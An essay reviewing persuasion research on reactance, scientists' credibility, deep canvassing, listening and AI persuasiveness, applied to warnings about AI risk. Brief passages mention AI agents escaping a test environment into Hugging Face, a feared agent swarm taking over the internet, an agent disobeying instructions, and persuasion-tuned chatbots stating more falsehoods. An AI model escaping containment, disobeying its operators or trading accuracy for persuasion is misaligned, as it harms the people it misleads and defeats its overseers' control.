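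Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants to test the chain of reactions that Brehm's theory predicts. According to Petrova's (2026) account, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, words such as "must" and "have to" made readers feel that someone was restricting their choices. Milder versions of the messages used words such as "could" and "consider". Readers who felt restricted became angrier and more critical, and those readers were less likely to agree with the message, though this last link was fairly weak. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so a speaker cannot rely on removing a few of them, such as exclamation marks, to prevent reactance.

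*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) gives figures for similar links from 33 studies. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.20 with reactance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Assuming equal groups and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of a mild one about 61% of the time. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. Multiplying these two correlations gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry, only about −0.05. On the same assumptions, the reader of the forceful message would be more persuaded than the reader of the mild one about 47% of the time instead of 50%.

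Even that may be too high, because the link between anger and persuasion is only a correlation. Some readers were probably angry because they already disagreed. But small effects are normal in research on message wording, and a campaign that repeats the same orders for years might do more damage than one leaflet.

Telling people what experts agree on may also provoke those who dislike the conclusion. Some researchers had suggested that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change cause this reaction, known as reactance, among conservatives. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) looked at 20 experiments on such messages, with 19,200 participants, and found that on average the messages moved attitudes slightly towards the consensus. Any reactance therefore did not cancel out the benefit overall, though some group may still have moved the other way.

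None of these results comes from warnings about AI. The studies that Ma and colleagues combined were about personal habits such as smoking and drinking, where the reader has something to give up. Most people can heed a warning about AI without giving up anything, at least at first. The warning may still threaten their freedom to make up their own minds, for example if the speaker says that no intelligent person could disagree. For a programmer who uses AI all day, a call to halt its development is closer to a doctor's order to give up a habit.

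### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Many scientists fear that recommending a policy will make them look like campaigners, and that the public will then stop believing their science. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. A member of the team explains in The Conversation that over 1,200 American adults read Wilson's biography and one Facebook post. The post had six versions, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy.

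Wilson's credibility was about the same in five of the six versions. Readers trusted him less only when his post called for building more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, also a specific and disputed policy, did not reduce their trust. The public therefore doesn't seem to distrust scientists simply for advocating a policy. Readers may have trusted Wilson less because they disliked nuclear power, or because they didn't expect a climate scientist to support it and wondered who had prompted him to. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and only the second involves persuasion knowledge.

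One post from a stranger is also much less advocacy than years of campaigning. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) varied both the topic and how controversial the scientist's solution was. Advocating a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Part of the effect depended on what readers thought his motives were, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Open partisanship seems to harm credibility more. In an experiment, 3,700 Americans found fictional academics most credible when their social media posts were politically neutral, and less credible the more strongly the posts leaned left or right.

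Nobody yet knows whether a call to halt AI development would affect a researcher's credibility the way the nuclear post affected Wilson's or the way the carbon post did. But the studies suggest that an AI scientist who recommends a policy should worry less about being seen as an advocate and more about the motive listeners might infer from that particular recommendation.

### The motives people see in AI warnings

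Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that talking about AI risks gets his company, Anthropic, accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of serving their funders.

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype argue that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The accusation has some force, because such a warning could attract investors whether or not it is true. But a financial motive does not make the warning false, and the accusation does not apply to academics and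 campaigners who own no shares in AI companies.

Some of Amodei's critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so making business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right, the warnings are poor marketing for AI, though they could still help Anthropic against its rivals. Amodei replied that the public's dislike of AI was a crisis of trust, which AI companies would have to fix by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer.

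Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei answers that the rules he has supported often exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn thinks large firms probably find regulation easier to comply with, but points out that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Listeners can partly check Sacks's claim, unlike most claims about motives, by reading a bill to see whom it exempts.

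The charge about funders concerns effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Its members have worked on AI policy in Washington, and critics see this as billionaires buying influence. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a dialogue about this criticism between Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and someone who works on AI policy. The policy worker rejects the idea that the movement serves billionaires' selfish interests, because most people in it are trying to help others rather than make money. Both still think some suspicion is fair. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in a huge fraud. Habryka believes Bankman-Fried had also come close to getting a law passed that would have given FTX something like a monopoly.

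They disagree about how much privacy this justifies. The policy worker says some colleagues asked friends to play down their connections, and dislikes this, but thinks people don't have to mention their connections if they answer honestly when asked. Habryka is stricter. He worries that when people discover a hidden network, they won't be able to tell who belongs to it and will distrust everyone. Persuasion knowledge gives a reason to take this worry seriously. A listener who knows about a connection from the start can allow for it. If she discovers it later, she has to reinterpret everything she has heard, and she has also learned that the speaker hides things.

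The last charge is that fear of AI is an ideology, a kind of religion for people who read too much science fiction. Lawfare quotes Amodei making a similar complaint, that some of the least sensible voices in earlier debates used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The usual reply is that a belief's origins do not settle whether it is true. But the charge still gives listeners a reason to treat agreement among these people as weaker evidence than it appears, since they may not have reached their views independently.

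### A chief executive who stays and a researcher who quits

Jacob Coxon is the researcher whose resignation Marta and Dennis heard about on the radio. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

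A few days later Amodei published his essay. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that had attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He called for slower progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but he did not propose to stop training models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei means what he says, but notes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the evaluators would soon lose their independence. In his view, they would either depend on the company's backers for good pay, or earn a fraction of what the company staff beside them earn and eventually apply for jobs there.

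Karpf also says that nobody can read the essay neutrally, and that readers will see either responsible leadership or more huckstering in it, depending on what they already think of Amodei. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that falls far short of what is needed. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw an attempt to hold back China. All these readers had the same text, so much of the disagreement came from what they already believed about the author.

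In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains why someone worried about AI risk might keep building AI. He thinks the size of the risk depends on who builds the systems and how, so a careful company can reduce it by taking part. He also claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it, but not always, and that by racing it encourages others to race.

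Coxon gave something up to issue his warning, and a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity when an insincere speaker would be less willing to make it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the AI employees who issue warnings are sincere, and 20% of the sincere ones would give up their shares to speak, compared with 2% of the others. Of 1,000 such employees, 100 sincere and 10 insincere ones would give up their shares, so a listener who sees one of them do so should be about 91% confident that the employee is sincere.

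That figure depends on which motive she suspects. Giving up shares is good evidence against greed but poor evidence against a wish for fame, and Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days. If 10% of the insincere employees would trade their shares for that much attention, her confidence should be only 67%. His remaining OpenAI shares make his motives harder to judge, because they could gain value if frightening claims attract investors and lose value if the warning leads to strict regulation.

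She learns much less when someone makes no sacrifice. With the original numbers, 400 of the 500 sincere employees and 490 of the 500 insincere ones would keep their shares, so someone who warns but keeps his shares still has a 45% chance of being sincere, down from 50%. Amodei's decision to stay in business is weak evidence that he doesn't believe his own warning, especially as he has given a reason for staying. It is a much better reason to check whether his proposals suit his company.

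A sacrifice is also weak evidence that the speaker is right. People have given up careers and fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks the lost shares protect Coxon from the charge of profiting, but complains that he offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposals for lawmakers. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as arguing that safety work at the companies is real but inadequate to the pressure they are under. Screenshots would do little to prove or disprove that claim.

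Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic, leads research there on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He agreed with Coxon in public and was more specific. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the company did not yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He is in a good position to know, and the admission does not flatter his employer. Listeners can still be suspicious, however. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recast the insiders' warning as a threat.

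### The case for stating the fear plainly

Listeners may also become suspicious when a speaker's proposals seem too small for the speaker's fears. Nate Soares (2025), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that this happens often. He thinks many people who work on AI policy fear extinction but talk about milder dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect a better reception. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest remark was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

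Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of whom were his friends, to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that this advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law.

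Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would help China win the AI race, and that J.D. Vance said it would protect large companies from new competitors. Both men treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares asked why anyone who believed that everybody was going to die would propose annual reports, and said that such a mismatch looks "fishy". In terms of persuasion knowledge, when the stated motive does not fit the request, listeners look for another motive, and regulatory capture is an obvious candidate.

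The weakness in this account is that listeners can notice a mismatch only if they already know how frightened the speaker is. Cruz and Vance may simply have disliked regulation, or listened to companies that did. Supporters of a mild proposal may also just have asked for what they thought they could get. One commenter on the essay thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and could not see which opponents it would have won over. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. He also concedes that the veto fitted both his theory and his friend's, so it was not evidence for one over the other.

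Other commenters objected to his advice that people should share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. One argued that a speaker should talk differently about claims the audience already accepts, claims it rejects and claims it has never considered. If the speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether he thinks they are idiots or whether he is an ideologue, and they lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" This commenter tells people openly that some of his claims are harder to accept than others. It is relatively easy to believe that AI will matter a great deal, but the claim that AI might want to take what people have needs more argument.

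Soares agrees that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe, and says he does not want anyone to pretend that something is obvious. He separates content from tone, using "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually fears in plain language, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. In his example, a speaker tells a senator what he believes, adds that the senator need not agree, and offers to discuss the reasons whenever the senator likes.

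Another commenter noticed that Soares's good examples are all statements about the speaker's own view, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it". The bad examples put pressure on the listener, as in "we can all agree". If that is right, a speaker can state an extreme fear without threatening anyone's freedom to disagree, and the research on reactance gives no reason to soften it. Soares does not always follow this pattern. He suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies do not, which invites them to defer rather than think.

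His evidence that plain speaking works comes mainly from endorsements of the book, and he is open about how selective it is. Few of the celebrities he and Yudkowsky emailed replied, and most of the AI professionals and elected officials they approached declined to comment. They had much more success with people they could reach through friends of friends. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time, which is an impressive rate but from a tiny group. They tried to record all their attempts, but the record soon became incomplete, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

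Even a complete record would not show that bluntness won the endorsers over, because nobody offered them a milder book for comparison. Soares's friend was surprised by the endorsements but still doubted that the same approach would have worked in 2023. One commenter thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that he had found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023. The policy worker in the dialogue with Habryka had heard secondhand that a congressional office had taken someone less seriously after that person mentioned existential risk.

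## What listening and respect change in a conversation

Soares advises speakers to state a fear plainly while leaving the listener free to disagree. This advice assumes that people think better, or at least less defensively, when a speaker treats them with respect. Political scientists have tested a similar assumption through uninvited visits to American voters' homes, on subjects where people rarely change their minds.

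### Ten minutes on the doorstep

They tested a method called deep canvassing. An ordinary canvasser makes her case and leaves, whereas a deep canvasser spends about ten minutes asking a voter what he thinks and exchanging personal stories with him. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes a script that community groups in Tennessee and California used in 2018 to build support for unauthorised immigrants. If one of those canvassers had visited Dennis, who runs the hardware shop, the conversation might have gone as follows.

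She asks for Dennis by name. She asks whether he thinks people who came to the country illegally as children should get legal status, and what he sees as the reasons on each side. He says everybody should wait their turn. She doesn't correct him or look disappointed, and says she is curious how he came to see it that way. She asks whether he knows any immigrants, and tells him about a friend of hers who is one. Then she asks about a time when somebody showed him compassion when he really needed it. He remembers a supplier who let him pay four months late in the winter when the shop nearly closed, and she answers with a story of her own. She asks what he thinks those stories have to do with her friend, hoping he will say something in his own words that does not fit his first answer. She waits until after this to correct common misconceptions and explain why she supports legal status. Then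 she asks whether the conversation has changed his view, and why.

Kalla and Broockman expected this to work because people often resist persuasion to protect their self-image. To change his mind, Dennis would have to admit he had been wrong, and he might feel that a stranger had manipulated him. Both are easier to bear if the canvasser does not judge him. He is also less likely to hear a story as an attempt to persuade him, and he has less reason to resist a conclusion he draws himself.

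Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) describes a 2014 study of the method, published in the journal *Science*, in which one short conversation seemed to have a lasting effect on people's views of gay marriage. The journal retracted the study months later, after its first author admitted to falsifying details, including the data collection. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had discovered the problems when they tried to repeat the work.

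In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) report that 56 canvassers in South Florida spoke with voters about transgender people, and that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. The conversations raised voters' ratings of their warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points. By comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

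People tend to tell a friendly visitor what she wants to hear, so the researchers hid the link between the visits and the surveys that measured their effect. They recruited voters by post for a series of online surveys on many subjects. Canvassers then visited the voters and had either the conversation being tested or a short one about something else, such as recycling, with each voter's group chosen at random. In later surveys, the researchers asked both groups about dozens of matters and never mentioned the canvassers. Only 501 voters came to the door and entered the study, and the result for policy was less clear than the result for prejudice. Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups in the first two follow-up surveys. A difference appeared in the third, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question.

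Kalla and Broockman later ran three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. They report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

| Experiment | Topic | What the conversation contained | Effect (*d*) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla (2016) | Transgender people | Voter's and canvasser's stories, stories on video, arguments | 0.16 | 3 months |
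| Kalla and Broockman, experiment 1 | Unauthorised immigrants | Voter's and canvasser's stories, arguments | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Experiment 1, short version | Unauthorised immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02, not distinguishable from zero | About 4.5 months |
| Experiment 2 | Transgender people | Voter's and canvasser's stories, a stranger's story on video, arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Experiment 2, video version | Transgender people | A stranger's story on video, arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
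| Experiment 3, by phone | Transgender people | Voter's and canvasser's stories, arguments | 0.04 | 1 month |

An effect of 0.08 is small. If scores follow a bell curve and we randomly pick one voter who got the full conversation and one who did not, the first would be more favourable to immigrants about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. The 0.08 average includes people who opened the door and soon closed it. Among those who got as far as stating their opinion, the estimate is 0.12, or about 53%. The full conversation added 4.7 percentage points to strong support for giving legal status to people who had arrived as children and finished high school, or about one extra strong supporter for every 21 people who came to the door.

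The effect is impressive mainly because it lasted. The final survey in the immigration experiment reached people four or five months after the visit, during which time President Trump had been warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border. The effect on policy views was still clear, though the effect on prejudice had become uncertain. In the second and third experiments, people who watched an opposing advertisement kept nearly all of their new attitude.

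People who ignore surveys and visitors might also respond differently from these voters. For the immigration experiment, the researchers wrote to 217,600 people, of whom 7,870 completed the first survey and 2,374 came to the door.

The short version matters most for people who warn about AI, because it resembles what many of them do. Canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, corrected misconceptions and gave their reasons, but four months later there was no evidence that this had made any difference. The short version took five minutes on average and the full one eleven, so voters may have needed more time. Kalla and Broockman reply that the longer version in their second experiment did no better than the shorter one, although they admit that the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

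### Separating the story from the listening

When canvassers dropped the stories in the 2018 experiment, they also dropped the sympathetic listening that went with them, so either could have produced the effect. Many practitioners credited the listening. *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) separated their effects. Trained canvassers, secretly working with the researchers, held video conversations of about ten minutes on unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening, which meant hearing out the participant's opinions without judging them.

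The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects were still present five weeks later. Listening made participants think better of the canvasser and give the subject more thought. But it did not make them more likely to change their views, and the story was just as persuasive without it.

Researchers had suggested that listening might persuade people by making them think harder, making them less defensive, or improving their opinion of the speaker. Santoro and colleagues found that listening made people think harder and improved their opinion of the speaker, but still did not persuade them. The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports some of their explanations. Being absorbed in a story may matter more than feeling heard, and liking or trusting a speaker does not necessarily change what a person believes. The result is more credible because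 two of the researchers, Broockman and Kalla, had earlier argued that listening helps and so had good reason to hope for the opposite.

The two sets of experiments fit together fairly well if deep canvassing worked through the story voters heard. In Kalla and Broockman's second experiment, some voters saw only a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's room. Canvassers neither told these voters a story of their own nor asked for one, and the conversations still had an effect. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) also distinguish three ways of using stories and find support for "perspective-getting", in which a person hears about the experience of a member of the group. On this reading, the persuasion came from the canvasser's account of her friend, and Dennis's memory of his supplier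 just made the conversation pleasant.

Listening may still help in ways that *Listen for a change* was not designed to detect. Its participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a voter at home can close the door. About 70% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation completed it, and fewer might have done so if the canvasser had interrupted them. A study of one conversation also cannot show whether people would welcome the same visitor back. The study was large, but it covered only one topic, on which most Americans already had an opinion.

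A campaign that wants votes would do better to spend its training budget on stories. But listening made people think more about the subject without pushing them towards the canvasser's side, which is close to what someone wants if she is asking people to consider an argument. In this experiment, then, attentive listening was not a covert way of getting people to agree, which is one possible objection to the method.

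Some participants may have used the extra thought to defend their first answer rather than reconsider it. Thinking harder also makes a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive, so the extra thought may have moved some participants toward the argument and others away from it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask participants what they had thought about.

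Stories raise the opposite worry. Kalla and Broockman chose them partly because people absorbed in a story are less critical and argue back less. *Stories in Action*, a review of research on narrative, explains how a writer can exploit this by having one character plead with another not to make a bad choice, so that the audience hears the whole argument without feeling targeted. This may help a communicator win, but it works against her if she wants her listeners to weigh the argument.

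Speakers can still use stories. The same review notes that stories also show how one event causes another, which people use to make sense of the world. A story about a father who fears for his daughter conveys how frightened he is, while an account of how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face gives listeners a sequence of events, so they can ask which step would have been easiest to prevent.

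### When the other person listens well

In deep canvassing, one person tries to persuade the other. Another group of researchers has asked what happens when two people who disagree listen to each other without trying to persuade. These researchers expect speakers to relax, examine their own opinions and perhaps moderate them.

Experiments on good listening have had mixed results. For *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and Leary ran four experiments, three of them with live conversations, in which the listening was poor, moderate or good. According to the paper's summary, good listening made speakers less extreme in their views and more likely to say their views had changed. *Harmony in Political Discourse*, by Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), found a more limited effect. Good listening consistently made speakers more open to political opponents, but it did not change their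 political attitudes, and it only sometimes made them more willing to talk to such people again. The participants recalled or imagined conversations, or watched a listener on video, so they may have missed some of what a live listener provides.

Ordinary people might be able to learn to listen well. In *Deep listening training to bridge divides*, Moin, Itzchakov and colleagues (2025) tested a course that the BBC and the British Council gave to adults aged 18 to 34 from around the world. The six-hour course ran over three weeks and covered attention, silence, body language and how to handle one's own urge to judge. The researchers compared 163 people who had finished it with 157 who had not yet begun. In both groups, pairs chose a topic they strongly disagreed on, such as whether marriage is essential to a healthy society. One partner spoke for five minutes while the other listened, then they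 swapped roles, and then they talked together for five minutes.

Observers in some of the online rooms saw better eye contact, posture and attention among the trained pairs, although the untrained pairs also did well. Trained participants felt closer to their partners. On questions about insight, such as whether the conversation had made them think more deeply about the topic, they averaged 5.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.74 for untrained participants. They also reported a greater change in their attitude to the topic, averaging 4.29 compared with 3.32.

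Moin and colleagues also predicted that training would make people less defensive. Training made no difference (the two groups averaged 2.39 and 2.42), perhaps because hardly anyone in either group felt defensive. People who apply for a course on talking to opponents are probably not very defensive to begin with.

The finding on attitudes is weaker than it sounds. It rests on a single question about whether people felt they had changed, and the researchers did not compare their opinions before and after. Trained participants had just finished a three-week course on openness, so they knew which answer was expected. The researchers checked that the two groups described their personalities in the same way, but this does not rule out a more specific wish to appear open-minded. The question also did not cover the direction of the change, so a person who had become more certain could truthfully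 have given a high score.

The insight score is more useful here. It is consistent with the extra thought that Santoro and colleagues found in a quite different setting, without a professional canvasser. In both studies, good listening had a larger effect on how much people reflected than on which side they took. However, the insight score is also self-reported, and people who feel they have thought deeply may be wrong.

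### Earning an opponent's respect

A conversation about AI will last only if each person respects the other. A speaker can treat her listener well and still strike him as a crank, and then he has little reason to examine her argument. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked what makes people respect a political opponent, deliberately setting aside what makes people agree with one.

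Most people think facts earn respect in a moral disagreement. Of 251 people asked what would make them respect an opposing view on a moral issue, 56% mentioned facts and statistics and 21% mentioned personal experience. A representative sample of 859 people also expected to have more respect for an opponent who relied on facts than for one who relied on personal experience.

The order reversed when people read about a particular opponent. In one experiment, 177 participants read about someone who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns. His view came from either something he had read or something that had happened to him, such as losing his job to new coal regulations. Participants thought the opponent with the experience was more rational and respected him more. The effect on respect was 0.38 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen reader of the personal version would show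 more respect than a randomly chosen reader of the factual version about 61% of the time.

The researchers then tested this face to face with 153 people they approached in public places in North Carolina. Each participant discussed guns with what seemed to be another passer-by but was a research assistant with memorised lines. The assistant always took the opposite side and gave either facts or personal experiences. Raters who did not know which version each participant had heard judged that participants treated the assistant as more rational, and with more respect, when the assistant spoke from experience.

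Further experiments found that an experience had to be relevant to earn respect. Having gone bankrupt, for example, did not raise a man's standing in an argument about guns. Experiences of harm earned more respect than harmless ones, such as taking a firearms course, though even the course earned more than facts did. Respect was highest for people who had suffered harm themselves, lower for those with a friend or relative who had suffered it, and lowest for those who had only read about a victim.

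The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, which used real statistics from gun organisations, real accounts of experiences with guns and a representative sample of 1,565 people. An opponent who described an experience still seemed more rational than one who gave statistics, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 56% in the same kind of comparison.

Kubin and colleagues explain the results by saying that people doubt experiences less than facts. Anybody can answer one statistic with another, but few will tell a mother that her daughter was not hit by a stray bullet. This reluctance to doubt helps the speaker more than it helps the listener judge the issue well. The mother's story is strong evidence that she has a reason for her belief but weak evidence about what a gun law would do, and a listener may easily treat it as strong evidence about the law too.

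Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who warn about AI base their fears mostly on reading and reasoning, the least respected basis in these experiments. The finding about harmless experiences may help them. A researcher can describe a time when an AI agent did what she had told it not to do, and say how that changed her mind. If the results carry over, her listeners should find her more reasonable than if she had opened with a survey of experts, but she would still need to give them the argument.

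Wording matters as well as content. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues use that term for language that signals a willingness to engage with an opposing view. They trained a computer program to recognise it and used the results to recommend acknowledging what the other person has said, pointing out areas of agreement, softening claims a little, and preferring positive phrasing to flat denial. In discussions between government executives, those whom the program and their partners rated as receptive were also seen as better colleagues and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict these judgments. On Wikipedia, editors who opened a dispute in receptive language received fewer personal attacks later.

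Readers also judged messages written this way to be more persuasive, but that is an impression, not a measured change of opinion. *Listen for a change* gives some reason not to equate the two, because people can think well of a speaker, and even call her persuasive, without changing their minds.

A speaker can follow the recipe and soften her claims while still speaking plainly, as Soares urges. She does both when she says, "I think this could kill everyone, and I can see why that sounds far-fetched." She would be hiding something only if she made the claim weaker than what she believes.

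### Persuasion without a relationship

In all these studies, one person talked to another. Researchers have recently tested how well a computer program can persuade people, and found that the program was more persuasive than any human in their experiments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. From this change, the researchers subtracted the change in a control group, whose members chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

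To find good human opponents, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants before the first experiment and invited roughly the best tenth to take part, alongside ordinary members of the public. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions so that they could argue the ones they expected to win. Each could earn a bonus for every conversation and a prize of up to £1,000.

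| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

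The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Debaters were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. No individual debater or layperson had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

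In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers then made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about 51 words at a time, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7.

This suggests that the AI won because it supplied more information, not because it understood people better. Hackenburg and colleagues favour that explanation, and they had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. The coached debaters' behaviour is compatible with it. They made 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before, but that was only about 1.6 more, from roughly three to four and a half, which is too few to expect a dramatic gain in persuasiveness.

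Other explanations remain possible. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so either could account for the result. A 51-word reply also leaves less room to acknowledge what the other person just said, and some of the AI's lead may have come from courtesy, which chatbots can keep up indefinitely. The slowed AI also had more exchanges per conversation than the debaters (6.4 versus 4.7), so the two were not perfectly matched.

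It is also unclear how the information affected people. They may have followed the reasons and found them good, or they may have noticed how many there were and concluded that somebody with so much to say is probably right. The number of reasons is a peripheral cue in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, and a listener who relies on it has not evaluated the reasons themselves. Doing so would have been hard in 14 minutes, with 1,760 words of policy claims to check and replies to write.

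In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied 19 AI models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants, and fact-checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive did so largely by getting them to pack in more information, and they also made the claims less accurate. So a chatbot tuned to change minds is likely to state more falsehoods than one that isn't, even if nobody told it to deceive. Human campaigners run a similar risk. A speaker who measures success only by how many people she has moved has no reason to drop a claim that works, and the more claims she makes, the smaller the share she can have checked.

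### From UK policy to AI risk

The chat results seem to contradict the doorstep ones, since debaters who gave arguments by text moved opinion by eight points, while canvassers who gave arguments without stories had no detectable effect. Timing may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues took their main measurement as soon as the chat ended, when participants knew what it had been about. Kalla and Broockman asked days, weeks and months later, in surveys with no visible connection to the visit. Some of the eight-point change would probably have faded, and some may have been participants being polite.

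The topics and formats also differed. The canvassers sought out voters who were hostile to unauthorised immigrants, and Americans had been hearing arguments about unauthorised immigration for years. The debaters chose whichever policies they thought easiest to argue. A participant who has agreed to a text chat will read a long factual reply, but few people would stand on a doorstep to listen to one.

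The risk of an AI catastrophe resembles neither case closely. Few people have the settled loyalties that make persuasion on immigration so hard, which ought to help a speaker with good arguments. But facts can settle less, because the argument depends on what systems not yet built will be able to do, whereas a debater on housing or rail fares can cite what has already happened. Marta could learn ten more facts about today's chatbots and still not know whether anyone will be able to switch off their successors. The source of such a claim may also matter more, since a person who hears from an AI system that AI is dangerous may wonder why its developer lets it say so. The chat experiments offer little guidance on this.

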